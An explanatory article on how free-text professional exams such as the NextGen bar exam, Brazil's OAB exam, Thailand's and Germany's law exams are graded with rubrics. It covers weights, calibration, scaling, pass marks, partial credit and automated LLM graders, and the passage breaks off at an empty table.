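# Rubric-based grading of free-text professional examinations

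## How a free-text professional exam is graded

A free-text professional examination is a test for entry to a profession in which candidates write answers in their own words. Bar examinations, which license lawyers, are a prominent example. A candidate typically reads facts about an imaginary client and writes an essay, a memo or part of a contract. German law candidates write a full opinion on a case, which examiners mark from 0 to 18. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of how people and software grade such work, calls an answer open-text when no answer key could list every acceptable version. Graders therefore work from a rubric, a written set of standards for awarding marks.

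Multiple-choice exams are cheaper and easier to mark than free-text ones. Livingston's *Constructed-Response Test Questions* explains that a test with many short questions covers more of the subject, so luck in the choice of questions matters less, and that machines can score it with no room for differences of opinion. But many skills are too complex for that format. A lawyer has to notice a problem that nobody has pointed out, then explain it to a client or a court, and picking one of four options shows little of this ability. Gundersen (2015) remarks that if writing did not matter, bar examiners could use multiple choice alone and save a lot of time and effort.

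The NextGen Uniform Bar Examination, written by the non-profit National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), combines multiple-choice questions with written answers. American states began to use it in July 2026, although equipment faults forced Washington to cancel its first sitting (Hill, *NCBE kicks in $50K to Washington bar examinee reimbursement fund*, 2026). According to NCBE's *The NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2026), 120 standalone multiple-choice questions provide breadth and carry 49% of the score. Three long "performance tasks", in which candidates work from a file of documents and a small library of law, carry 30%. Six sets of shorter questions about a client's situation, some of them multiple choice, carry the other 21%. The exam is meant to measure minimum competence, the least that a new lawyer must know and be able to do to practise safely.

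### Writing the question and the rubric

Preparation for grading begins well before the exam. In *Quality Control for Developing and Grading Written Bar Exam Components*, Case (2013) recommends that whoever writes a question also write its grading guidelines, its rubric and a full model answer for graders to consult. Independent experts then check the law, and recently admitted lawyers try the question under timed conditions. This work took at least two years for the essays and performance tests of the older Uniform Bar Examination, which NextGen is gradually replacing. Gundersen (2016) notes that writing the grading materials often exposed faults in the question itself. Writers who have to specify what earns each point can see whether the facts in the question support it.

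Suppose an examiner drafts this question. Dana mops the floor of her café just before opening and puts out no warning sign. Paul walks in reading his phone, slips, breaks his wrist and loses two weeks' pay. The state follows comparative negligence. Can Paul recover damages from Dana?

The examiner might attach this ten-point rubric:

| Expected element | Points |
|---|---|
| Identifies negligence as the claim | 1 |
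| Lists what Paul must prove: duty, breach, causation and damage | 1 |
| States the duty: a business must take reasonable care to keep its premises safe for customers | 1 |
| Applies the facts on breach: a wet floor at opening time, and no sign | 2 |
| Explains that Paul would not have fallen on a dry floor | 1 |
| Explains that a fall was a foreseeable result | 1 |
| Identifies the damage: the broken wrist and the lost pay | 1 |
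| Explains that Paul's own carelessness with the phone reduces his damages | 2 |

Each row lists an expected element, which is one thing an answer should contain. The number beside it is its point weight, the share of the marks the examiner assigned to it. This is an analytic rubric because graders score each element separately and add up the points. It is also task-specific because it couldn't be used to grade a question about contracts. A general rubric uses one set of descriptions for many questions, such as "accurate and thorough" for the top mark, and the grader must work out what thoroughness requires for each question.

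### Training the graders

Two graders can read even this small rubric differently. One might decide that "Dana should have been more careful with the mop" states a duty, and the other that it only hints at one. Examiners try to settle these disagreements through calibration, in which graders practise on the same answers until their marks agree. Gundersen describes a version in which graders mark the same ten or more answers, compare the results and argue out the differences, then repeat this with a second set and perhaps a third.

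NextGen graders also receive benchmark answers, which are sample answers with a mark and an explanation of it. The grading software hides other pre-marked answers among the real ones to catch graders whose standards drift over time (Light and Shoemaker, 2025). Two graders mark every written response independently. According to NCBE's *NextGen UBE Constructed Response Guide* (2025), the software averages their marks if they fall within a set range; otherwise, a team leader or a group of graders decides the final mark.

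Colorado dropped its separate regrading stage in 2013. The Colorado Office of Attorney Regulation Counsel's *Holistic Grading*, a public account of the state's procedure, explains that marks should be more uniform when graders do all the work in one stretch, while they are focused and freshly calibrated. Colorado's graders do nothing else for several days, and they stop at regular intervals to mark the same answer and compare their marks.

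### Awarding the points

Here is a short answer to the café question:

> Paul can sue Dana for negligence. A café owner must take reasonable care to keep the premises safe for customers. Dana failed to do so, because she left the floor wet at opening time and put up no sign. Paul would not have slipped on a dry floor. He broke his wrist and lost two weeks' pay. Dana must pay for all of his losses.

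An analytic grader scores the answer on each row of the table. The answer names the claim (1 point) but doesn't list what Paul must prove (0). It states the duty (1), uses both facts on breach (2), links the fall to the wet floor (1) and identifies the damage (1). It doesn't mention foreseeability (0) or the phone (0). The total is 6 out of 10.

That total depends on the weights as much as on the answer. If the examiner thought the phone mattered most, she could move the two points from the first two rows to the last row, and the same answer's score would fall to 5.

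Under holistic grading, the grader reads the whole answer and gives it one mark for overall quality. Colorado's graders have guidelines that list the expected elements, but they base the mark on their overall impression instead of adding up points. On a scale from 1 to 6, one holistic grader might give this answer a 4 for its clear order and good use of the facts. Another might give it a 2 or 3 because a lawyer who overlooks the phone and then promises Paul all of his losses has given bad advice. A grader using the analytic rubric can't act on that judgment. The answer misses two points for leaving out comparative negligence and loses nothing more for the false promise. But the candidate or a second grader can check the rubric's mark line by line.

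In practice, grading combines analytic and holistic methods. For the written part of a NextGen performance task, graders score each legal issue separately, as in an analytic rubric, but they judge holistically how accurate and thorough the treatment of each issue is, using a general scale from 0 to 4.

### From points to a scaled score

In absolute grading, the grader compares the answer with a fixed description of each score level, regardless of how other candidates did. In relative grading, the grader compares it with the other answers in the same group. If nearly everyone overlooked Paul's phone, the answer above might be among the best and earn a 6 out of 6. Gundersen states that the strongest papers deserve the top mark even if none of them covers every point, and that a paper with some content can still get a 1 if the rest are strong.

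The older exam used relative grading because essay scores are hard to compare between sittings. Examiners can reuse some multiple-choice questions, which lets them measure whether a test has become harder and correct the scores, a procedure called equating. Essay questions are too memorable to reuse, so examiners cannot be sure whether low marks in February come from a hard question, weak candidates or a harsh grader. Relative grading avoids this problem because graders only have to rank the answers.

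Graders must use the whole scale. If a grader gives every answer a 3, the question no longer distinguishes between candidates. Giving most answers the same mark has a milder version of this effect and reduces the question's influence on the total score.

The ranking then has to become a score that means the same thing everywhere. For the older exam, NCBE adjusts the written marks so that, within each state, they have the same average and the same spread as the multiple-choice scores. In its simplest form the calculation is:

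scaled written score = multiple-choice mean + multiple-choice SD × (raw written score − written mean) ÷ written SD

The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely scores spread around their average. Suppose the written marks in one state average 30 with an SD of 6, and the multiple-choice scores average 140 with an SD of 15. A candidate with 36 written marks is one SD above the written average, so her scaled written score is one SD above the multiple-choice average, or 155. If the graders were uniformly harsh, her raw mark and the written average would fall together, and her scaled score would not change. The multiple-choice and written parts each count for half of the final score.

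In *Breaking the Cycle*, Foster and Gutowski criticize relative scoring and scaling as a flawed basis for future standards and argue for a rubric-based assessment of minimum competence. NextGen has moved some way in that direction by adopting absolute grading, with the same rubrics in every state. Light, Reshetar and Shoemaker (2024), of NCBE, call absolute rubrics easier for graders to apply and for candidates to understand. Eight years earlier, Gundersen, also of NCBE, wrote that it would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, for graders to hold a standard steady from one sitting to the next. The two views do not quite contradict each other, because she was writing about states that each graded in their own way, without common software or routine double grading. But the difficulty she described remains, and the new exam still relies mainly on its multiple-choice questions to keep scores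 comparable over time.

### Setting the pass mark

NextGen combines the weighted parts into one score between 500 and 750. In May 2025 NCBE brought together more than 80 judges, practising lawyers, law teachers and bar officials to decide what score should be required to pass. Their three days of work began with a description of the "minimally qualified candidate", a person who knows the core law, spots the significant issues and writes at a functional level, but may still need guidance with complex analysis (Schwartz, 2025).

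The panellists used the modified Angoff method for the multiple-choice questions, estimating what percentage of minimally competent candidates would get each one right. For each written question, they read real answers without knowing the marks and picked two that seemed only just good enough. If trained graders had given those two answers a 3 and a 4, the threshold for that question would lie between 3 and 4. On the last day, the panel considered what pass marks and failure rates would be reasonable, to check whether its judgments were too harsh or too lenient.

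NCBE weighed this work together with a statistical comparison of the old and new exams. Its *Guidance Brief on the Recommended NextGen UBE Passing Score Range* (2025) recommends a pass mark between 610 and 620. Each state chooses its own pass mark, so a candidate with 613 would pass in a state that chose 610 and fail in one that chose 615. The café answer's 6 out of 10 is only part of the candidate's total, so a strong performance elsewhere can make up for it.

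### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the consistency of marks, including whether another grader would give the same one. According to Case, a candidate's result should not change from pass to fail because a different person graded the paper or because the exam contained different questions. Validity is the extent to which the mark reflects professional competence.

A mark can be reliable without being valid. Two graders who counted the words in each answer would agree perfectly but learn almost nothing about anyone's ability as a lawyer. With the café rubric, graders could agree on 6 out of 10 every time, but the mark would still be a poor guide to competence if the examiner had given too little weight to the issue a client most needed to hear about. Adding detail to a rubric may help graders agree, but it cannot correct a bad choice of what to reward.

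An experienced lawyer may see quality in an answer that no checklist would have covered. If an equally experienced colleague does not see it, the candidate's licence depends on which of them grades the paper. McClellan (2010) concludes in *Constructed-Response Scoring* that an inconsistent measurement cannot support an appropriate decision about a candidate. Examiners need grades that are consistent and that also reflect the quality of the answer, and agreement between graders is direct evidence only of consistency.

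### What an automated grader does

An automated grader is software that assigns the marks. In recent studies it is usually a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce a plausible response to the text it receives. The operator supplies the exam question, the candidate's answer and an instruction to grade, usually with a rubric or a model answer. The program writes its grading as text, such as points for each expected element with a sentence of explanation, and ordinary code can add up the points.

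For the café answer, the model would have to decide, as a human grader would, whether "Paul would not have slipped on a dry floor" also earns the point for foreseeability. Operators can instead ask the model for a single holistic mark or have it choose between two answers. Models commonly generate text with some randomness, so the same answer can receive different marks on two runs. The model produces its written explanation by the same process as the mark, and a fluent explanation does not guarantee that the mark is right.

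## What official rubrics contain

Official rubrics differ mainly in how much the examiners decide before grading starts. Brazil's bar examiners assign a tenth of a point to the signature block of a petition, while a German examiner may grade a long legal opinion without any list of points. A detailed rubric leaves graders fewer judgments to make and gives more power to whoever chose the items and set their point values.

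### Brazil: fractions of a point

The Brazilian Bar Association (Ordem dos Advogados do Brasil, or OAB) examines future lawyers in two phases. *Automatic Legal Writing Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), which uses the exam to test language models, describes a first phase of 80 multiple-choice questions and a second phase of free text. In the second phase, candidates choose one of seven fields, such as criminal or tax law, draft one legal document worth 5 points, and answer four questions worth 1.25 points each. The preparation company Aprova's guide, *OAB 2021 temas mais cobrados* (2021), gives the pass mark as 6.00 out of 10, with no rounding.

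For each paper, OAB issues an "answer standard" in two parts. A commented answer explains the reasoning and law the examiners expect, and a table divides the points among specific elements.

In the administrative-law paper of OAB's *44º Exame de Ordem Unificado* (October 2025), candidates draft the petition that opens a lawsuit for Fred, a civil servant whom a ministry has suspended for 180 days for resisting an assigned task without good reason. The commented answer calls for an action against the federal government, in the federal court for Brasília, to annul the punishment. Candidates must argue that the disciplinary case came too late, because officials learned of the misconduct on 31 May 2022 and opened the case on 20 June 2024, just outside the two-year limit. They must also argue that an employee with a clean record who caused no damage deserved only a warning, that the law caps suspensions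 at 90 days, and that the official who punished Fred could suspend him for at most 30. The examiners name the statutory article behind each argument.

Official rubrics specify some answers exactly and allow alternatives for others. In the civil-law paper of June 2025, candidates defend a tenant against eviction, and OAB's *43º Exame de Ordem Unificado* (2025) calls for them to correct the stated value of the claim from R$100,000 to R$48,000, which is twelve months' rent. In the labour-law paper from the same sitting, OAB accepted any of three articles of the civil procedure code as the basis for an interim order. OAB's *46º Exame de Ordem Unificado* (2026) uses the same format, specifying the type of action, the court and the supporting articles for a client who wants to free a property from seizure.

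Graders turn such an answer into marks with the point table. These are the last rows of the administrative-law table in OAB's *XXVIII Exame de Ordem Unificado* (2019), for a petition whose claimant seeks, among other things, a pension and the cost of a funeral:

| Expected element | Possible scores |
|---|---|
| 7.2 Requests a pension for the claimant | 0 / 0.20 |
| 7.3 Requests repayment of the funeral expenses | 0 / 0.20 |
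| 8. Requests the production of evidence | 0 / 0.10 |
| 9. States whether the claimant wants a conciliation hearing | 0 / 0.10 |
| 10. Requests court costs (0.10) and lawyers' fees (0.10), or requests both together as the "burden of defeat" (0.20) | 0 / 0.10 / 0.20 |
| 11. States the value of the claim | 0 / 0.10 |
| 12. Gives the place, date, signature and OAB registration number | 0 / 0.10 |

Suppose a candidate ends her petition like this:

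> I ask the court to order the defendant to pay the claimant a monthly pension, to repay the funeral expenses and to bear the court costs. The value of the claim is R$200,000. Rio de Janeiro, 5 May 2019. [Signature and OAB number]

The candidate earns 0.20 each for the pension and the funeral, and 0.10 each for the request for costs, the value of the claim and the signature block. She forgot the lawyers' fees and gets nothing for evidence or the conciliation hearing, so her total for these rows is 0.70 out of 1.00.

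The grader hardly has to judge quality. A carefully argued request for a pension and a bare one both earn 0.20 in row 7.2. This should help graders agree. Nagl reports that yes-or-no decisions produce more agreement than finer scales, but adds that this is partly because coarse labels discard information.

The weights are easier to dispute. The five rows from evidence to signature are worth 0.60, which is 12% of the petition and a tenth of the points a candidate needs to pass. They would be much the same in any petition, so candidates can memorize them. The civil-law table from the same sitting begins similarly, with 0.10 for addressing the right court in Rio de Janeiro and 0.10 for the case number. One defense of these items is that a lawyer who forgets them files a defective document. But OAB does not round scores, so a candidate can fail with 5.90 for missing one such item.

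### Points for citing the law

A Brazilian table can also split the points between a conclusion and its legal basis. Law Insider's *Direito Administrativo*, a page on a site that collects legal documents, contains a table that appears to come from an older OAB exam. It covers one question in two parts about the Federal Court of Accounts, which audits public spending:

| Expected element | Possible scores |
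|---|---|
| Part 1. The court acted correctly (0.3), under article 113, §2 of Law 8,666/93 (0.3) | 0 / 0.3 / 0.6 |
| Part 2. The court has no power to halt the contract, because it must notify Congress, under article 71, §1 of the Constitution | 0 / 0.3 |
| Part 2. If Congress does not act within ninety days, the court decides, under article 71, §2 of the Constitution | 0 / 0.35 |

The rows add up to 1.25 points, the value of one question. A candidate who states all three conclusions correctly but cites no law earns 0.3 of the 0.6 points in part 1, because the table scores the citation separately. In part 2, each row is all or nothing and includes an article. A lenient grader would treat the article as a reference for the examiner and give both rows full points, for a total of 0.95. A strict grader would treat it as part of what the candidate must write and give no points for either row,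 for a total of 0.30. A rubric that counts in hundredths of a point can therefore still leave two graders 0.65 points apart, about half the value of the question.

Nagl criticises rubrics that credit bare results, because they reward guessing and penalise sound answers that reach a different result. Half the points in part 1 go to a conclusion that a candidate has an even chance of guessing. OAB's more recent papers discourage the opposite shortcut, which is citing a provision without giving reasons. In the October 2025 exam, a note under each question tells candidates to give reasons and warns that merely citing a provision earns no points. One question asks whether the government must pay a builder for materials he had already delivered to the site when it reduced the scope of the contract. The expected answer is yes, at the documented purchase price adjusted for inflation, under article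 129 of the procurement law. A candidate who correctly cites article 129 but writes nothing else gets none of the 0.60 points available.

### Letting candidates see the rubric

Brazilian candidates can check their own work against a preliminary answer standard, which OAB (2025) scheduled for release on the day of the exam, 22 February 2026. The final standard and the preliminary results were due on 17 March. Candidates could appeal from 18 to 20 March, and OAB planned to announce its decisions on 1 April.

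The first version of the standard is provisional, and the 2019 papers carry a warning that it represents only an expected answer and may change until the final version appears. OAB can also withdraw an item completely. OAB's *Comunicado* (2025), a notice dated 28 February, annulled part A of the third criminal-law question, gave every candidate the points for that part and left the question's other items in place.

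This remedy works only if the rubric gives the cancelled part its own points, since an examiner who gives one overall mark has no separate points to remove. Part A had its own points, so OAB could remove it without regrading anything else. However, candidates who had answered part A well lost their advantage over those who had left it blank.

An itemised public standard also makes appeals easier to argue. The candidate above can point to row 10, show that she requested the court costs and ask for the 0.10. The drawback is that future candidates can learn which stock phrases earn points, since the formal items recur from exam to exam.

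### A medical exam with larger units

Brazil uses a similar format outside law. The Revalida is the exam for doctors who trained abroad and want to practise in Brazil. Its final answer standard, *Padrão de Resposta Definitivo Revalida* (2024), includes a four-part question on viral hepatitis. The first two parts, worth 2 points each, ask whether a positive rapid test for hepatitis B or C needs a confirmatory test, and why. The third, worth 4 points, asks which further tests are essential to assess how severe the liver disease is and how it affects the patient. The fourth, worth 2 points, asks for two pieces of initial advice for the patient.

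The question itself shows the point values, so candidates know while they write that the choice of further tests is worth as much as both questions about confirmation. OAB also shows the values for the parts of its shorter questions, each worth 0.60 or 0.65 points. But a value for a whole part leaves more for the grader to decide than a value for each line. For example, a doctor who correctly says that hepatitis B needs no further confirmation but gives a poor reason has earned some of the 2 points, and the grader can't tell from the value alone how many.

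### The Multistate Essay Examination: issues with weights

The Multistate Essay Examination (MEE) is the essay part of the older American bar exam. For each question, NCBE gives graders an "analysis", a detailed discussion of every issue the facts raise, with a suggested resolution for each. Graders therefore give credit for legal issues and the reasoning about them, which may run to several paragraphs, rather than marking individual lines as present or absent.

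The materials also give each part of the question a weight, which graders use to decide how much that part should matter when they rank the answers. The weights do not convert directly into a score. In an example from Gundersen (2016), a candidate who does very well on a part worth 25% is not assured of the top mark unless she also does well on the rest, compared with the other candidates.

Suppose the analysis for the café question gives 60% to whether Dana was negligent and 40% to Paul's own carelessness. An answer that covers negligence perfectly but never mentions the phone would always earn 60% under a fixed rubric. On the MEE's relative scale, it might get a 6 or a 3, depending on how many other candidates noticed the phone.

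NCBE finishes the analysis after the exam. The following weekend, graders and members of the drafting committee read real answers from around the country and may refine the materials or change the weights before the final version goes out a day or so later. OAB also revises its standard after the exam, but by then it has already shown candidates a first version. NCBE's procedure lets examiners correct a weight that looked reasonable on paper but worked badly in practice. It also means that candidates' answers influence the standard.

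Each state chooses its own scale. NCBE trains graders on a scale from 1 to 6, which has no middle value, so a grader who finds an answer average must decide whether it is slightly above or below average. Gundersen adds that five grades would remind graders of the school marks A to F and tempt them to settle on a C. Graders cannot distinguish a hundred levels of quality, so a 100-point scale is less precise than it looks, and she suspects that many graders who use such a scale mark in tens.

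States could also use the same NCBE analysis differently, as background reading in one state and as a checklist in another. Colorado grades holistically, but Gundersen acknowledges that some other states may award points from the rubric regardless of how other examinees performed. She accepts this as long as those states do it consistently and spread out the scores.

A relative mark is hard to appeal. If a 4 means "better than the 3s and worse than the 5s", a candidate cannot prove an error from her own paper and the analysis alone, because she would also need to see the other answers. The Colorado Office of Attorney Regulation Counsel allows no regrading or appeals because, it says, it could not regrade one essay without regrading the entire pool.

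### NextGen: from relative to absolute rubrics

Light and colleagues call NextGen's switch to an absolute scale perhaps the most significant change to grading. The switch required rubrics that describe what earns each score, because graders cannot rely on comparing answers with one another. A grader who ranks answers needs to know which issues matter and roughly how much, but she can see from the other answers what a strong performance looks like.

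Each written question has its own fixed scale and a definition of the knowledge and skills each score level requires. Graders receive a scoring guide with the question's rubric, the documents candidates saw, clarifying notes and annotated benchmark answers. NCBE divides the points among defined elements and allows partial credit only in whole points.

Here is how the café rubric's entry on breach might look in this format:

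| Part of the scoring guide | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Rubric | 2 points: explains that Dana was careless, using both the wet floor at opening time and the missing sign. 1 point: uses only one of these facts. 0 points: uses neither. |
| Grading note | Accept "she warned nobody" as a reference to the missing sign. |
| Benchmark answer | "Dana was careless because she didn't put up a sign." |
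| Annotation | 1 point. The answer uses the missing sign but overlooks that Dana mopped just before customers arrived. |

The notes and benchmarks give graders guidance that point values alone cannot. The OAB table on the Court of Accounts left graders to guess whether an answer that omitted the article lost all the points in the row. A note could state the rule in one sentence, and a benchmark could show an answer without the article beside the score it deserves. According to Light and her co-authors, the benchmarks are also meant to show the different ways candidates can earn the points, so that graders do not look for one particular wording.

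NextGen's units are larger than OAB's, though. Graders still judge quality when they score the use of facts from 0 to 2 or the treatment of a legal issue from 0 to 4. NCBE calls this analytic scoring and expects it to be more reliable than a single holistic mark. The term describes how the points are added up better than how graders score each element. NCBE also found that writing such rubrics takes several attempts. After early pilot tests, it revised how specific they were and how the questions were worded.

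The new rubrics are absolute, so a difficult question should lower the average raw mark. Gundersen explains that consistent relative grading instead gives written marks the same average and spread at every sitting, however hard the questions are. Those marks don't reflect an essay's difficulty until NCBE scales them to the multiple-choice results. In a January 2024 field test with more than 4,000 final-year law students and recent graduates, NCBE reported average difficulty values between 0.51 and 0.63 for the written formats, where 1 would mean full credit for everyone. A low value can still come from weak candidates or severe graders, but it gives examiners a result they can investigate.

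Relative grading pushes graders to use the whole scale, an advantage that an absolute rubric gives up. In Gundersen's example of a 10-point scale, nobody covers every issue, so a strict absolute grader awards no 9s or 10s. The scale shrinks to eight points, and the question counts for less than its official weight. If most candidates earned similar marks on NextGen's performance tasks, differences in their total scores would depend more on the other parts of the exam.

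The practical case for the change is strong for large states. Light and colleagues point out that these states had to rank thousands of answers consistently, and under relative grading each state did so on its own. With a single absolute national rubric, graders in small and large states work from the same text, even if they disagree about how to apply it. Candidates benefit less directly than they do in Brazil, because NCBE has published a general guide to the scoring method, but the scoring guides for live questions are on a secure grading platform.

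### Thailand: a grid of results and reasoning

Thailand's bar exam has ten essay questions in each of four sessions, and examiners mark every question from 0 to 10. They use one public regulation for all of them. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, translate its criteria, which combine two judgments. The examiner decides whether the candidate's final answer matches the official model answer, and then how good the reasoning is:

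| Quality of reasoning | Final answer differs from the model answer | Final answer matches the model answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unusable | 0 | 0–1 |
| Somewhat acceptable | 1–2 | 2–5 |
| Acceptable | no tier | 5–6 |
| Good | 2–4 | 7–8 |
| Very good | no tier | 9–10 |

The eight filled cells are the regulation's eight tiers. An examiner picks a tier and then a score within its range. Where a question raises several issues, she first decides how many points each issue is worth, then applies the criteria to each issue separately.

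Under the Thai regulation, good reasoning earns 7 or 8 points out of ten when the final answer matches the model and 2 to 4 when it doesn't, so a wrong conclusion loses at least three points. A session pass requires roughly half marks, so a candidate cannot reach the pass level on any question where her answer differs from the model. A correct answer with unusable reasoning earns at most 1 point, less than a wrong answer with good reasoning. A lucky guess is therefore worth less in Thailand than in the Brazilian table on the Court of Accounts, where the conclusion alone earns half the points for part 1.

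Because the ranges overlap, examiners can give the same score for different reasons. A 2 could mean a wrong answer with somewhat acceptable reasoning, a wrong answer with good reasoning, or a correct answer with somewhat acceptable reasoning. A candidate who wants to improve needs to know which, since she may have to learn more law or explain herself better.

The score also depends heavily on how the examiners word the model answer. The café answer concluded that Dana must pay for all of Paul's losses. If the model answer is "Yes, Paul can recover damages", the conclusion matches, and an examiner who finds the reasoning good gives 7 or 8. If the model answer is "Yes, but his own carelessness reduces them", the conclusion differs, and the same reasoning earns between 2 and 4. Under the ten-point rubric, this answer scored 6, because it could lose only the two points assigned to the phone for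 a mistake about the phone.

The Thai authorities issued the regulation to standardise how examiners use their discretion, but examiners keep much of it. The regulation contains no weights for individual steps and no description of what separates "somewhat acceptable" from "acceptable". Akarajaradwong and colleagues explain that examiners draw these distinctions from their training and experience. The regulation also has no rule for an answer that reaches the right result but omits the decisive statutory provision. One examiner may consider the reasoning unusable and give it 0 or 1, while another may consider it good and give it 7 or 8. Three examiners disagreed on this point in a grading experiment. The Brazilian table had the same ambiguity, but only 0.65 of a point on a ten-point exam depended on it.

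### Germany: a fixed scale and optional points

German law sets a scale of 0 to 18 for the state law examinations but largely leaves examiners to decide how to arrive at a mark. Examiners usually have a model solution. Some note what each part of it is worth, and a few turn this into a binding grading sheet, but the law requires neither. Each examiner sets their own standards for a task, which may differ from those of another examiner grading the same question, but must apply them equally to every script.

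Examiners may depart from a point scheme even if they wrote it themselves. Nagl cites a 2014 Federal Fiscal Court decision on the tax adviser exam that treats such a scheme as a grading aid, not a binding rule. In Brazil, by contrast, the scheme is binding, and OAB had to issue a public notice to remove one part of one question.

The schemes that German examiners do write differ in how they allocate marks. Some assign every mark to a step of the expected solution, either in points or as a percentage of the total. Others reserve some marks for structure, legal style and language, and one proposal sets this share at 15 to 25%. Still others set aside marks that the grader may award on overall impression.

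Suppose the examiner reserves 2 of the café rubric's 10 points for structure and style and scales the existing table down to 8. The answer that earned 6 out of 10 now gets 4.8 for content, and the grader can raise it to anything up to 6.8. A colleague can check that decision if the scheme states what the 2 points reward, such as a clear order and a separate conclusion on each issue. Otherwise she can only form her own impression. Nagl would therefore exclude a free pool of points from any rubric for an automated grader. He would accept a small overall component, perhaps a tenth of the points, if the grader must give a written reason for using it. This seems a sensible compromise, because it lets an experienced lawyer reward strengths the rubric did not foresee but requires an explanation.

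The examiner still has to convert raw points into a grade from 0 to 18. No general formula turns 60% into a particular grade, so the conversion is part of the examiner's evaluation. Under the case law that Nagl summarises, examiners may not rigidly fix the performance needed to pass without considering average results. The German scale is therefore absolute in form, but candidates' general performance can influence the pass line. Once set, the conversion applies to every script.

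Candidates have a right to the essential reasons for their grade, but not to margin notes justifying every point. A Brazilian candidate can check a public table to see where they lost a tenth of a point, while a German candidate has to challenge the examiner's reasons, for example by showing that a solution marked as wrong was defensible.

### The rubrics side by side

| Exam | Unit of credit | Weights | Scale | What candidates can see |
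|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, bar exam (OAB) | A single element, sometimes one line of a petition | Fixed for each element, often 0.10 or 0.20 | 0–10; 6.00 to pass | Preliminary standard on exam day; final standard with the preliminary results |
| Brazil, medical exam (Revalida) | A part of a question | Fixed; 2 or 4 points in the hepatitis question | 10 points for that question | Point values in the question; final answer standard |
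| United States, MEE | A legal issue and the reasoning about it | Suggested for each part; NCBE may adjust them after the exam | Relative, commonly 1–6 | Final analysis goes to graders; Colorado allows no appeals |
| United States, NextGen | A defined element or legal issue | Fixed, in whole points | Absolute, set for each question | General guide to scoring; live scoring guides stay on a secure platform |
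| Thailand | The final answer and the reasoning on each issue | None for individual steps | 0–10 in eight overlapping tiers | The general regulation |
| Germany | Whatever the examiner chooses | Optional and not binding | 0–18 | Essential reasons for the grade |

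## How points are allocated when an answer departs from the rubric

A rubric is harder to apply when an answer departs from the examiners' solution, as many do. A candidate may reach the right result for a bad reason, argue well for a different result, or make one early mistake that affects everything after it. The score for such an answer depends on how the examiners defined the points and whether they planned for answers of that kind.

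### What earns credit

Examiners can attach points to a result, to an issue that the candidate spots, or to a reasoned step. The last row of the café rubric offers 2 points for explaining that Paul's carelessness with the phone reduces his damages. Small changes to that wording change who gets the points:

| Wording of the row | "Paul recovers 70% of his losses." | "Paul was reading his phone." | "Paul was reading his phone, but no customer expects a wet floor at opening time. He was not careless and recovers everything." |
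|---|---|---|---|
| Concludes that Paul recovers less than his full losses | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mentions the phone | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Explains that Paul's carelessness reduces his damages | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Discusses whether the phone made Paul careless, and what follows for his damages | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The first wording rewards a guess. The second is easy to check and tests whether a candidate notices the problem, but a bare list of topics would earn full marks. It also gives every issue equal weight, whereas Nagl reports that graders of law essays give more credit for the treatment of major issues than of minor ones.

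The third candidate reasoned more than the other two but gets no points under the original wording, because the examiner built the expected result into a row that appears to test reasoning. Nagl's remedy for such disputes is a criterion that credits the argument whatever its result, as the last wording does. Under that wording, the third candidate gets 2, while the answer that promised Paul all of his losses without mentioning the phone still gets 0 for the same conclusion. However, a grader now has to decide what counts as a discussion.

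### Yes-or-no criteria and partial credit

A grader can label each criterion met or not met, or use a third label for answers that partly meet it. The clearest comparison comes from outside law, in *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which tested AI systems that write research reports. Human experts wrote 2,593 criteria for 101 tasks. Nine people and three language models then judged 303 reports, labelling each criterion satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied.

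The researchers used macro F1 to measure how closely each model's labels matched the people's. For each label, an F1 score combines how often the model was right when it used the label with the share of the people's uses of the label that the model found. Macro F1 is the average of these scores across the labels, and 1 is a perfect match. The models scored between 0.53 and 0.57 with three labels and between 0.72 and 0.76 with two, a gain of roughly 0.2.

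This is weaker evidence for yes-or-no criteria than it appears, because nobody judged the reports a second time. The researchers produced the two-label results by merging "partially satisfied" into "not satisfied", which turned a disagreement into an agreement whenever a person had chosen one of those labels and a model the other. A model guessing at random among three equally common labels would score about 0.33, and merging two of the labels would raise the score for the same guesses to 0.50. The real models were not guessing, so this does not explain the whole gain, but it shows how much merging labels can raise a score by itself. It also illustrates Nagl's objection that coarse labels raise agreement partly by discarding information. The comparison covers only agreement between models and people, and two human graders might gain more or less.

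Each of the three AI systems scored 6 to 8 percentage points lower when partly satisfied criteria stopped earning half credit. Their order stayed the same, and Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell systems apart. But in an exam with a fixed pass mark, a drop of that size could make a candidate fail.

Deng, Farber and Tang (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, found a similar pattern in short answers: a language model matched expert grades well on two-way decisions but less well as the rubric became finer. The direction of the effect therefore seems dependable, at least for models, but this doesn't establish whether coarser marks are better.

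Examiners can sometimes keep the detail and still ask yes-or-no questions. The 2 points for breach in the café rubric, for example, could become two rows worth 1 point each, one for the wet floor at opening time and one for the missing sign. A candidate who uses only the sign still gets 1 point, and the mark now shows which fact she missed. Nagl recommends this compromise, with one step for each expected piece of legal reasoning and a few yes-or-no requirements under it. He adds that splitting criteria into ever smaller items does not always help. The persuasiveness of an argument, for instance, has no obvious parts to score separately.

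The wording of the criteria also affects agreement. Sharma and colleagues found that agreement rose by 1 to 4 points when they put short examples inside the criteria, but fell by 15 to 22 points when they had a language model expand the criteria with extra qualifications and examples.

### An answer that never reaches part of the rubric

Small units do not help when a candidate's solution makes a whole section of the rubric irrelevant. In Nagl's example, question A is worth 4 points and step B is worth 6, but a candidate reaches B only by answering yes to A.

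Ben offers to sell Anna his piano for €2,000. Anna replies by email, "Sounds good, I'll confirm on Monday." Ben sells the piano to someone else that weekend, and Anna pays €2,600 for a similar one. The candidate must decide (A) whether the email created a contract and (B) how much Ben owes Anna if it did. The model answer is that there was a contract and Ben owes €600, the extra cost of the replacement.

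Three candidates answer:

- Clara argues that Anna postponed her decision until Monday, so there was no contract and Ben owes nothing. This is defensible.
- David also finds no contract, but his reason is that only signatures on paper can create one. This is wrong. He gets 1 point for seeing that the email was the issue.
- Emma finds a contract, explains it well and states the rule on damages correctly. She then awards Anna the full €2,600, although Anna never paid Ben anything. This fresh mistake inside B costs her 2 points.

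| Candidate | A (of 4) | B (of 6) | Score out of 10 | Score out of the points reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
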